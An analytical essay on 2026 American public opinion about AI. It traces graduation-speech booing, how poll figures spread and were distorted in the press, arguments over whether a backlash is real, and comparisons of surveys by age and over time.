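Booing is poor evidence of how many people feel this way, though. A few hundred people can make a stadium sound hostile, while those who are indifferent or pleased stay quiet. Journalists also had a reason to report the speeches that went badly. Schlott (2026), in *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, a New York Post column, counted at least 25 graduating classes that had heard a speech about AI. Audiences booed some speakers who praised AI and cheered others who criticized it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told graduates of Carnegie Mellon University, which is known for computer science, not to fear the future, and Axios heard no objection. Caulfield's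 arts graduates had more to fear from software that writes and draws.

Some of the jeering was about things other than AI. Malone said the students around her shouted about Schmidt's name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Being named in the files does not in itself imply wrongdoing. At New York University, students booed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, largely over his politics.

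Many of the graduates who booed had probably used AI to help earn their degrees. Fortune (2026) reported on May 19 that 57% of American college students used AI in their coursework every week and 20% used it daily, according to a study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation.

The anger may have begun before AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy*, cited research by the economists David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson, who found that despair among young American workers had been rising since about 2012 to 2014. Housing, health care and student debt had become more expensive, and good entry-level jobs harder to find. On this account, AI is the most visible symbol of a much older grievance, and people who boo it are expressing anger about the economy.

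That may explain why the speakers' audiences were so ready for a quarrel, but not why anger about AI rose by nine points in a single year, since the despair had been building for more than a decade. Still, if Lichtenberg is even partly right, feelings about AI will depend on the job market as well as on what AI companies do.

### How the same figures spread

The conservative news site Breitbart retold Axios's article on May 18. Around the same time Semafor, another news site, published a short item with the same figures, without naming a pollster: 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, over 50% had negative views of it, and 18% of young people felt hopeful. The figures come from at least two polling companies, so Semafor probably took the selection from Axios.

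The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) then repeated the three figures and credited Semafor. The Star published AFP's story in Malaysia on May 20 as *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026). The 18% figure had probably passed from Gallup through Axios and Semafor to AFP, and the story no longer gave the survey's date, its sponsors or the question asked. For polling, these articles all rely on one journalist's choice of numbers, so they provide less separate evidence of a backlash than they appear to.

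Some of the numbers also changed. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, copied long passages from Axios and added that 70% of Americans under 30 had a negative attitude to AI, a figure Axios had not given. The most likely source is the 70% of all adults who thought AI was moving too fast. In China, a column by Qiu Lin (2026) on a financial website also attributed the 70% to young Americans alone. Its headline, in translation, was that 70% of young Americans hate AI.

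More established outlets made smaller mistakes of the same kind. In his article on the graduates, Lichtenberg wrote that Gen Z workers were more than three times as likely as older workers to say AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Gallup had compared the Gen Z workers who saw greater risks with those who saw greater benefits, and had not surveyed any older workers for the study.

Two days later, *3 reasons kids hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) correctly reported Gallup's changes in percentage points but claimed that Gen Z was leading the resistance to AI. Its main new evidence was a survey of more than 5,000 consumers by the research company Numerator. Among people who did not use AI, 57% of Gen Z said they were not open to adopting it, compared with 32% of baby boomers. Lichtenberg concluded that older Americans were more open to AI than young ones.

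But those percentages apply only to non-users, who are a small part of Gen Z. Gallup found that 19% of Gen Z never use AI. If 57% of those are unwilling to start, committed refusers are about 11% of the generation. Baby boomers would have the same share of refusers if only a third of them did not use AI, because 32% of a third is also about 11%, and a larger share if more than a third did not. The Numerator figures show that young non-users are unusually firm, which fits their high rate of anger in Gallup's survey, but not that the young are more opposed to AI than the old.

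### Reporting that used other evidence

The backlash argument does not depend on these articles, which would be weak support on their own. Several news organizations reached similar conclusions without the Gen Z survey, and two of them published before Axios did.

The New York Times news story *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026), published in late April, relied on a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of American adults saw AI as a force for harm rather than good. Most of the story is about people who had not been politically active before. An evangelical pastor in Texas began speaking at churches after an AI companion nearly ended a friend's marriage. A musician in Idaho objected to AI trained on copyrighted songs, and he and his wife founded a local branch of PauseAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development. Farmers in Indiana sued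 to stop a data center 300 yards from their home.

Mickle found similar complaints about AI from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, a political breadth that a poll about speed can't show. The number of activists was still small. PauseAI had 30 active local groups, up from five in 2025, and its Boise group had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. Some of the groups had money from wealthy donors, so their growth doesn't reflect public anger alone.

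In May, the Times used the Gallup survey as evidence of a backlash in an opinion column, *Why College Grads Are Booing Their Commencement Speakers* (Goldberg, 2026). Goldberg described Americans as rebelling against AI and cited the 18%. She also wrote that almost half of Gen Z thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but Gallup had put that question only to those with jobs, and only about AI in the workforce. An earlier opinion column, *A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready* (Wallace-Wells, 2026), used polling by Heatmap instead. Voters were two points more likely to support than to oppose a new data center in their community in September 2025, but 24 points more likely to oppose one by February 2026.

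That swing of 26 points is more relevant to the industry's growth than any of Gallup's questions to Gen Z. So is a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. AFP borrowed three other poll figures for its story, but it cited this poll from its own interview with Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank in Washington.

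The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) appeared on May 13, four days before Axios's article. It quoted Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who said that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, were not convinced they would be among AI's winners. If he is right, companies will not gain people's trust merely by describing AI's benefits more cheerfully, because the distrust comes from experience with earlier products.

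The most thorough independent account was the Wall Street Journal's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026). Amrith Ramkumar and colleagues, who did not cite the Gen Z survey, reported that voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed four council members a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center, and that someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed another data center. Joining a Facebook group takes little commitment, but by the opponents' own count, membership in groups opposed to data centers had roughly quadrupled since December, to about 360,000.

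The Journal also reported that AI had risen in importance to people faster than any other of the 39 political issues that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had followed over the previous year. It still ranked below the economy, immigration and foreign policy. An issue that rises quickly from a low starting point can decide a vote on a local data center, where voters have few other issues to consider, without deciding a national election.

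One of the Journal's polls suggests less agreement between the parties. Gregory Ferenstein, working with researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, found that about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats thought America should accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible. Yet 68% of Republicans had told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. If both polls are accurate, nearly a fifth of Republicans must hold both opinions. Some may want America to stay ahead of other countries while wishing the whole race were slower. Others may not have firm views and respond to whichever idea the question brings to mind.

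The opponents also want different things. Bart Snyder, the Indiana farmer, supports Trump and told Mickle he would join forces with anyone who was against data centers. He objects that the one next door would use more than four million gallons of water a day and could drain the pond where he fishes. A different site or cooling system might satisfy him but would not satisfy the musician in Idaho, who objects to how companies train AI. This variety makes it easier for opponents to find allies in any given town, but it also gives the industry a chance to settle with some of them separately.

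## The view that the backlash is overstated

Most people who doubt that a backlash has begun accept that Americans view AI unfavorably, but doubt that Americans care enough to act on it. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument on social media in early May. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes it at length. Hall thought a populist backlash might be coming but wrote that "we're not there yet."

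His main evidence was a Blue Rose Research (2026) ranking that placed AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance. Pollsters call an issue's importance to people its salience, which is separate from the side they take, so someone can tell a pollster that AI is harmful and then vote based on the price of groceries.

But AI also rose fastest on that list, and Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's polling that voters considered AI a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Americans have fought over those three for decades in courts, legislatures and elections. An issue that most voters rank low can still have large effects if a minority cares strongly about it.

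Hall also compared AI with social media, which Americans had disliked for ten years without any "meaningful political action." That period included protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, so he thinks protests and violence over AI don't prove much either. The comparison is useful, but social networks could grow while needing little from local communities, whereas AI companies need sites for data centers, plenty of electricity, and often a vote by local officials.

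Hall predicted that a real backlash would come when unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people blamed AI. The national rate was 4.3% in April, according to The Washington Times, so it would have to rise above 6%. That may be a sensible threshold for a national movement, but people can object to a data center's noise or water use whether or not unemployment rises.

McGuire cites similar evidence in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. AI was not on Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to voters, yet McGuire expects it to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because he thinks it will disrupt people's lives more as it improves. He and Hall both think the strongest reaction is still to come.

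### Wary or enraged

On May 18, The Donut's news digest *AI backlash is building across America* summarized another version of the argument, attributing it to unnamed commentators on the right. They held that Americans were "wary about AI but not enraged" and that people who had used it were cautiously optimistic. In their view, the backlash story persisted because it appealed to the fears of journalists and their highly educated readers.

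"Wary" describes most people better than "enraged." In the July poll by Gallup and Bentley University, 52% of adults said AI did equal amounts of harm and good. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, published in June, reported that 61% thought AI had a strong capacity to relieve suffering and open up new possibilities. Supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were equally likely to agree. Even in Gallup's Gen Z survey, fewer than a third said AI made them angry.

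But the people outside that middle group lean heavily negative. In the July poll, 39% saw more harm than good, which leaves at most 9% who saw more good than harm. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

The December 2025 article *What the public really thinks about AI* also described the public mood as "unease and ambivalence" rather than hate. It cited a Blue Rose poll in which 40% were optimistic about AI and 36% pessimistic. In late January, Blue Rose found 18% optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure. Optimism is unlikely to have halved in a few weeks, so the questions or answer options probably differed. The share of pessimists barely changed, which suggests that they hold firmer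 views than the optimists.

The claim about journalists is harder to test. It has some support, since one set of figures spread from Axios to Semafor and AFP, and people who write for a living have their own reasons to fear software that writes. But if the backlash were mainly a worry of educated, well-off people, better-paid Americans should be the most hostile to AI. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, a commentary by Stewart and Tanner (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives evidence to the contrary. It reports that 34% of workers earning $100,000 or more use AI, compared with 9% of those earning under $30,000, and cites a survey suggesting that people with higher incomes are also the most excited about it.

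Some conservative writers think the fears about AI are exaggerated but don't deny the backlash. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) takes that position in its title. The June Washington Times column described a growing mood of resistance among young Americans and argued that it helped China.

### What executives and investors noticed

Some AI executives doubted the backlash because they hadn't noticed one. Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that the negative polls surprised them, because they considered AI as inevitable as the internet. Rahul Vohra, who runs the AI-powered email service Superhuman Mail, said of the polling, "We don't really see that."

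Vohra may have been describing his customers accurately, but people who dislike AI don't pay for an AI email assistant. The staff of AI companies have a similar blind spot. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a September column, contrasted employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with an average manager. The employees spend all day with rapidly improving AI and their evenings discussing it. The manager mostly uses it for searches and better emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The executives' surprise is therefore weak evidence against the polls.

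Not all AI executives were surprised by the backlash. *Anthropic CEO warns tech titans not to dismiss the public's AI concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in January that companies could not promise abundance, keep much of it for themselves and expect nobody to complain. He said "you're going to get a mob coming for you" if they handled it badly.

Investors' behavior is better evidence for the doubters, since investors lose money if they underestimate the problem. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) reported on May 22 that they didn't seem worried about the backlash and were still pouring money into AI companies. Some may have been nervous, as Jefferies had told its clients, but too few to stop the investment. SpaceX did warn in its prospectus that governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as very disruptive, but companies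 list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expected restrictions.

### The growth in use

The strongest evidence for the view that the backlash is overstated is that Americans keep using AI more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% used one every day.

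Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one, while the 2026 figure is for all adults who say they ever use them. The change probably didn't create the rise, because few people who have heard nothing about chatbots would knowingly use one, and the older wording also counted anyone who had tried a chatbot once and given up. Pew's figures for ChatGPT were also rising before the wording changed, from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and reached 44% in 2026 with the new wording.

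Users also seem to benefit. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly 61% of users reported help and 10% reported harm. For creativity, the same calculation gives 43% of users reporting help and 22% reporting harm. About seven in ten users said chatbots made no difference to their happiness, and a similar share said the same about their relationships.

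Pew's fieldwork ended before the graduation speeches and the rest of the spring's bad publicity, so it can't show whether people cut back afterward. In late August, Richter (2026) published newer figures in *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S.*, from a consumer survey by the data company Statista. A quarter of respondents said they avoided AI wherever they could, 28% were excited about it, and 15% called themselves early adopters. Richter gives no earlier figures for comparison, so these don't show a trend, but they do suggest that committed avoiders are a large minority.

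Global opinion also seems to lend some support to the view that the backlash is overstated. In the Stanford data that Axios cited, the share of people worldwide who expect more good than harm from AI rose slightly to 59% in 2025, which shows that hostility isn't an automatic response to the technology. But a global average can rise while American opinion falls, and the figures predate the events of 2026.

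A year before these polls, some writers were already using AI's growing usefulness to argue against its critics. In early March 2025, Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, described a "backlash to the A.I. backlash." He cited the technology columnist Casey Newton, who had accused skeptics of ignoring how fast AI was improving; the polling analyst Nate Silver, who thought the political left was neglecting AI; and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. They argued that AI was powerful and that people should take it seriously, which could be true even if the public disliked it. Klein was worried about how unprepared the government was.

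Read agreed that chatbots had become more reliable and that more people had found real uses for them. But he hoped that wider use would help the skeptics, because people who use AI regularly learn its flaws and stop seeing it as magical. Excitement among Gen Z's daily users fell over the following year, as he would have expected, though the Gallup survey can't show that familiarity caused the fall.

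### Use without approval

People can use a product while disliking it or its effect on the world. In the Futurism article *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, Landymore (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same Pew report, because views of AI were negative even though more people than ever used it.

Some people feel they have no choice but to use AI. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), a 20-year-old student in North Carolina said she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. In the Statista survey, 18% said they used AI but felt bad about it. Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in a February Gallup poll, more employees were using AI frequently and more were alarmed that new technology would replace their jobs.

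Competition could increase both the use of AI and resentment of it. If other applicants use AI to improve their applications, anyone who refuses is at a disadvantage, so people may use it while wishing nobody did, and its rising use would be one of the things they resent.

Other use is barely a decision. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines show by default. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) estimated that 99% of Americans had used a product containing AI in the previous week, nearly two-thirds of them without realizing it. Figures like these are almost no evidence of approval. Chatbot use is better evidence, because people usually have to seek a chatbot out. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted by Willison (2025), acknowledged that much of AI's growth came from companies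 bundling it with other products, but he pointed out that individuals were also choosing to download chatbot apps, which were at the top of nearly every app store.

In Gallup's Gen Z survey, the people who used AI most were the least anxious about it. But *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. This shows that a country can adopt AI widely while its people remain worried about it, though not that using AI causes fear, because wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

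In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that people welcomed earlier technologies but feel that companies are forcing AI on them. He therefore rejects the idea that the backlash is the usual skepticism about change. His explanation fits AI features in search engines and office software better than it fits ChatGPT, which tens of millions of Americans chose to try.

### Messaging, products, trust and policy

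Some people who accept that AI is unpopular think the industry has explained itself badly. Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios in April that the first AI company to understand communication "is going to win." OpenAI's Sam Altman blamed rivals who talk about danger, and described Amodei's warning of a serious employment crisis as "fear-based marketing." Altman had himself made similar predictions, saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop," according to a passage in The Atlantic that Currier reposted. In May 2026 he wrote that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term.

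Fortune (2026) supported the messaging theory in August with an example from the airlines. They stopped using the word "safe" in public after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, because the word reminded passengers of danger. Fortune argued that Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous AI also reminded people of danger. But airlines also had to make flying safe, because avoiding the word would have reassured few people if planes had kept crashing.

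In TechCrunch's *AI was supposed to win people over by now*, Perez (2026) reports that Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky blamed the products, saying the industry wasn't making things that "regular people" like. This may explain annoyance at unwanted features in email and televisions, but it is less convincing for chatbots, since most users told Pew that chatbots made them more productive.

In a social media post on August 15, Amodei denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust." In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that ordinary people had been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, so a marketing campaign would not win them over. They would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually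 curing cancer," he wrote. He accepted the criticism that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

This explanation is convenient for Amodei, whose warnings had attracted much of the blame. He had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that he and Altman had softened their message about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. But a 2023 Brookings analysis cited by Stewart and Tanner supports the explanation. It found that the youngest Americans had lost confidence in big technology companies faster than any other group, when chatbots were still new.

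Stewart and Tanner agree that better public relations won't solve the problem, but they put more weight on what people expect to lose. They argue that new technologies create winners and losers, that policy determines who loses, and that much of Gen Z expects to lose. Persily's comment in The Atlantic about Americans who don't expect to be among the winners supports this, and the magazine's writer added that anyone who hoped a change in messaging would end the backlash had misunderstood it. Stewart and Tanner want protections for workers, intellectual property and the environment, and they doubt that voluntary steps, such as companies' promises to pay for their data centers' electricity, will be enough.

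Their case is weaker on jobs. They write that AI isn't currently causing mass disruption and that some companies may be using it as an excuse for layoffs. If people fear losses that mostly haven't happened, an obvious source of that fear is the executives who predicted them. So messaging may have helped create the fear even if it can't remove it now. People who believed the warnings have little reason to believe reassurance from the same executives. The softer message had no obvious effect in its first few months. The Pew figure Axios cited in April had 50% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, and the one TechCrunch cited in August had 52%.

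Amodei's remedy also differs from the one Stewart and Tanner propose. A cure for cancer would be an enormous benefit and might well improve the industry's reputation, but it would not replace the job a graduate had lost to AI or lower the electricity bill of someone living near a data center.

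## What other polls show about age, party and change over time

The Gallup survey covers one generation over two years and has no questions about politics, so polls of all adults are better evidence of whether older Americans and both parties share Gen Z's mood about AI, and whether that mood is new. Journalists mostly quoted answers to the question of whether AI is advancing too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. In 2026 the share answering "too fast" ranged from 44% to 71%, depending on who asked and how.

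### The pace question

Axios's figure of over 70% came from the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9 to 11. YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" The published results list only three answers: too fast, at the right pace and too slowly. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people a slightly different question: "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" This time they could also say they didn't know, and 12% gave that answer.

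The share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71% to 65%, probably because the later poll added a "don't know" option rather than because opinion softened. The fall is larger than the margin of error for a change, which is 4.9 percentage points because each poll has a margin of 3.5. But the 65% is a share of all respondents, including the 12% who didn't know. Among the other 88%, the share is 74% (65/88).

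The two polls also suggest how undecided people answer when there is no "don't know" option. If opinion stayed the same for those three weeks, about half of the undecided 12% would have answered "too fast" in the first format, and most of the rest "the right pace." So offering "don't know" seems to lower the share answering "too fast" by about half the share who choose "don't know."

Pew's February survey offered a similar option, and Gottfried and colleagues reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16% weren't sure. In a January Fox News poll, 59% of voters said too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted the most recent poll, of 2,140 adults, from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports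 that 64% held that view.

| Poll (2026) | What it asked about | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI "moving" | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February | AI "advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | The pace at which AI is advancing | 71% | 27% | 2% | not listed | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI "advancing" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
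| AP-NORC, September | AI technology in the U.S. "developing" | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The exception is the 44% in Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), from an April survey by the firm Public First. Politico called the figure a plurality, meaning that more people chose "too quickly" than any other answer. Its story doesn't give the question's wording or the other results, but many respondents may have had no view. When the same poll asked about the influence of special interest groups on politics, 41% said they had too much, 23% the right amount and 12% too little, while the other 24% chose none of these. If as many people had no view on the pace of AI, the 44% would be 58% of those with a view, close to the Fox result.

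A second comparison supports this. Alberto's newsletter compilation, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, lists two polls that asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In Politico's poll, conducted by Public First, 43% said they did and 33% said the opposite, compared with 57% and 34% in NBC News's. Leaving out people who chose neither side shrinks the difference between the polls from 14 points to six. So Public First's polling seems to produce a large undecided group, which probably explains much of the low figure. The wording or the choice of respondents must explain the rest.

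Two of the polls found that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the spring's bad publicity, including Gallup's findings on Gen Z's anger and the booing of graduation speakers. The September result doesn't show a rise since then, but it doesn't establish a fall, because a different pollster asked the question and asking about AI "in the U.S." may have reminded some people of competition with China.

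### Whether young adults are more negative

In YouGov's first May poll, adults under 30 were the least likely age group to think AI was moving too fast, at 64%, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and older. They were also the most optimistic about AI's long-term effects, at 33%, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64. And 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was likely to create economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people over 45.

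Yet in the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. YouGov found that people who expected shared gains tended to be optimistic about AI, while people who were very worried about jobs tended to be pessimistic. Young adults were more likely than others to hold both beliefs, so their overall opinion could have leaned either way. But pessimists well outnumbered optimists in every age group.

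The age pattern was similar in YouGov's next poll. Among adults under 45, 45% expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 32% negatively. Among older adults, 31% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one.

Other pollsters found young people more negative about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and older (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and found an even wider gap between the youngest and oldest (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

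| Poll (2026) | Answer | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | 71% |
| Pew, February | AI will be bad for society | 48% | 35% | 40% |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI will be bad for the U.S. | 47% | 30% | 39% |
| Bentley-Gallup, published in July | AI does more harm than good | 47% | – | 39% |
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 55% | 59% | 52% |

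NBC News found the widest difference of all in a poll of 1,000 registered voters, which ran from February 27 to March 3, almost the same days as Gallup's Gen Z survey. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, reported that 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, a net rating of −20. Alberto reported a net rating of −44 among voters aged 18 to 34. If the same share of them were neutral as in the whole sample, about 58% had a negative view and 14% a positive one. Only part of the sample was that young, so the group's net rating could easily be off by several points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

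### Question and sample

Some of this disagreement comes from the questions. Older people are much more likely to say they aren't sure about AI. In Pew's February survey, 21% of adults over 65 were unsure about its effect on society, compared with 8% of adults under 30. The younger group was also 13 points more likely to give a negative answer, while about the same share of each group gave a positive one. The youngest adults were more negative partly because more of them had made up their minds. Among those who gave a view, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected a bad effect.

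The same difference may explain why YouGov's older respondents were so worried about speed. On Pew's question about pace, which let people say they were unsure, between 61% and 65% of every age group said "too quickly." Suppose that as many people in each group were unsure about speed as about AI's effect on society. If Pew had not offered that option and half of the unsure had chosen "too quickly," a figure of 63% would have become about 74% for the oldest group and 67% for the youngest. If the unsure had divided like everyone else, the figures would have been 80% and 68%, close to YouGov's 79% and 64%.

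But that can't be the whole explanation. Almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's results, yet *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people 60 and older. Older people's doubts also don't explain why a third of YouGov's youngest respondents were optimistic about AI, when 14% of Pew's expected it to be good for society. Pew let people answer that the good and bad would balance out, which lowers the positive share in every age group. But the gap between YouGov's and Pew's figures is 19 points among the youngest and only nine among all adults.

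The remaining difference is in how the pollsters recruit their samples. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, the kind least reliable for young adults. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, and all four found young adults more negative than older adults on at least one broad question about AI.

Careless answers from young volunteers may be one cause, but probably a small one. Someone clicking at random on the pace question would choose "too slowly" a third of the time. Only about 3% of YouGov's youngest respondents gave that answer, so at most about a tenth of that group can have clicked at random. Removing that many random responses would raise the share saying "too fast" from 64% to about 67%, still far below the oldest group's 79%. A more likely problem is that young people who volunteer for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others their age,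 which weighting by age or education would not correct.

The polls with random recruitment deserve more weight on the question of harm, and they show young adults among the most negative. The polls don't consistently show that either the young or the old are more worried about the speed of AI.

In Pew's June survey, the oldest group was at least as concerned about AI as the youngest, which suggests that the backlash is not a conflict between young and old. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 4% of people 65 and older were more excited than concerned. They are also the group least likely to use chatbots, which may explain why so few are excited.

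### What young adults fear about jobs

The polls agree that young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. They differ on whether young people fear for their own.

In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March, 29% of adults under 30 were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, and 58% were not. Among people aged 30 to 49, 44% were worried. Yet in the summer, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment in general, more than any other age group. YouGov's higher figure for personal worry came from a question about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, so a student could have been thinking of a parent's job.

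This makes the jobs explanation for Gen Z's anger more specific. Young adults are more worried about the job market they will spend their careers in than about their current jobs, which most don't seem to think AI is about to take.

In late July and early August, the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for Axios' *Youth poll*, and 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios noted that research suggests fewer jobs have been lost than that figure might imply. Both findings can be true, because one layoff can affect the answers of many friends and relatives. If each respondent knew 100 workers, and one worker in 300 had lost a job to AI, about 28% of respondents would know at least one worker who had. Some respondents may also have blamed AI for layoffs with other causes.

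In the same poll, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, or more comfortable. Because the figure combines those two answers, it is weak evidence against a backlash. It includes people who disliked AI just as much in 2026 as in 2025. Still, fewer than three in ten felt they had become less comfortable, which is hard to reconcile with the steep falls in enthusiasm that Gallup measured. People often misremember what they used to think, so surveys repeated each year measure change more reliably.

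Young adults were unhappy about many things besides AI, and 48% rated the national economy as poor. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described them as "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and thought AI was an easy thing to blame. This supports the argument that some of the anger at AI is really about the economy, although it doesn't show how much.

### Change since 2021

Pew has the longest series on how Americans feel about AI. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited, as Park reported in August.

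| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65+ | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the increase among all adults came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so the increase came during the months when most Americans first heard of chatbots. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded differently and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The different wording probably had little effect, because the 2021 and 2022 results are nearly the same.

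The overall figure on Pew's question has been high but stable since 2023, staying between 50% and 52%. This counts against the claim that a wave of hostility arrived in 2026. It also contradicts Alberto, who concludes from dozens of polls that American pessimism about AI has been deepening since at least 2022 and has not leveled off.

Although the total held steady, concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12. In 2023 the youngest adults were 19 points less concerned than the oldest, but by 2026 the difference was four points. The share of the youngest group who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

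The Bentley-Gallup survey shows the same pattern on a different question. Among all adults, the share who said AI does more harm than good dipped to 31% in 2025 and then returned to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, it went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Adults under 30 are about a fifth of all American adults, so these figures also give a rough estimate for adults 30 and over. About 42% of that older group saw more harm than good in AI in 2023, about 30% in 2025 and about 37% in 2026. Young adults were about 12 points less negative than older adults in 2023 and about 10 points more negative in 2026. Among older adults, the rise from 2025 to 2026 reversed only part of the earlier fall.

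Gallup measured a large improvement in all adults' views of AI from 2023 to 2025, while Pew measured almost none. Differences in the questions may explain this, because a person can decide that AI does less harm than they had feared and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life. Negative answers to YouGov's question about AI's effect on society rose sharply in the months before June 2025, within the period when Gallup found improvement. These numbers are not enough to date the change in adult opinion precisely.

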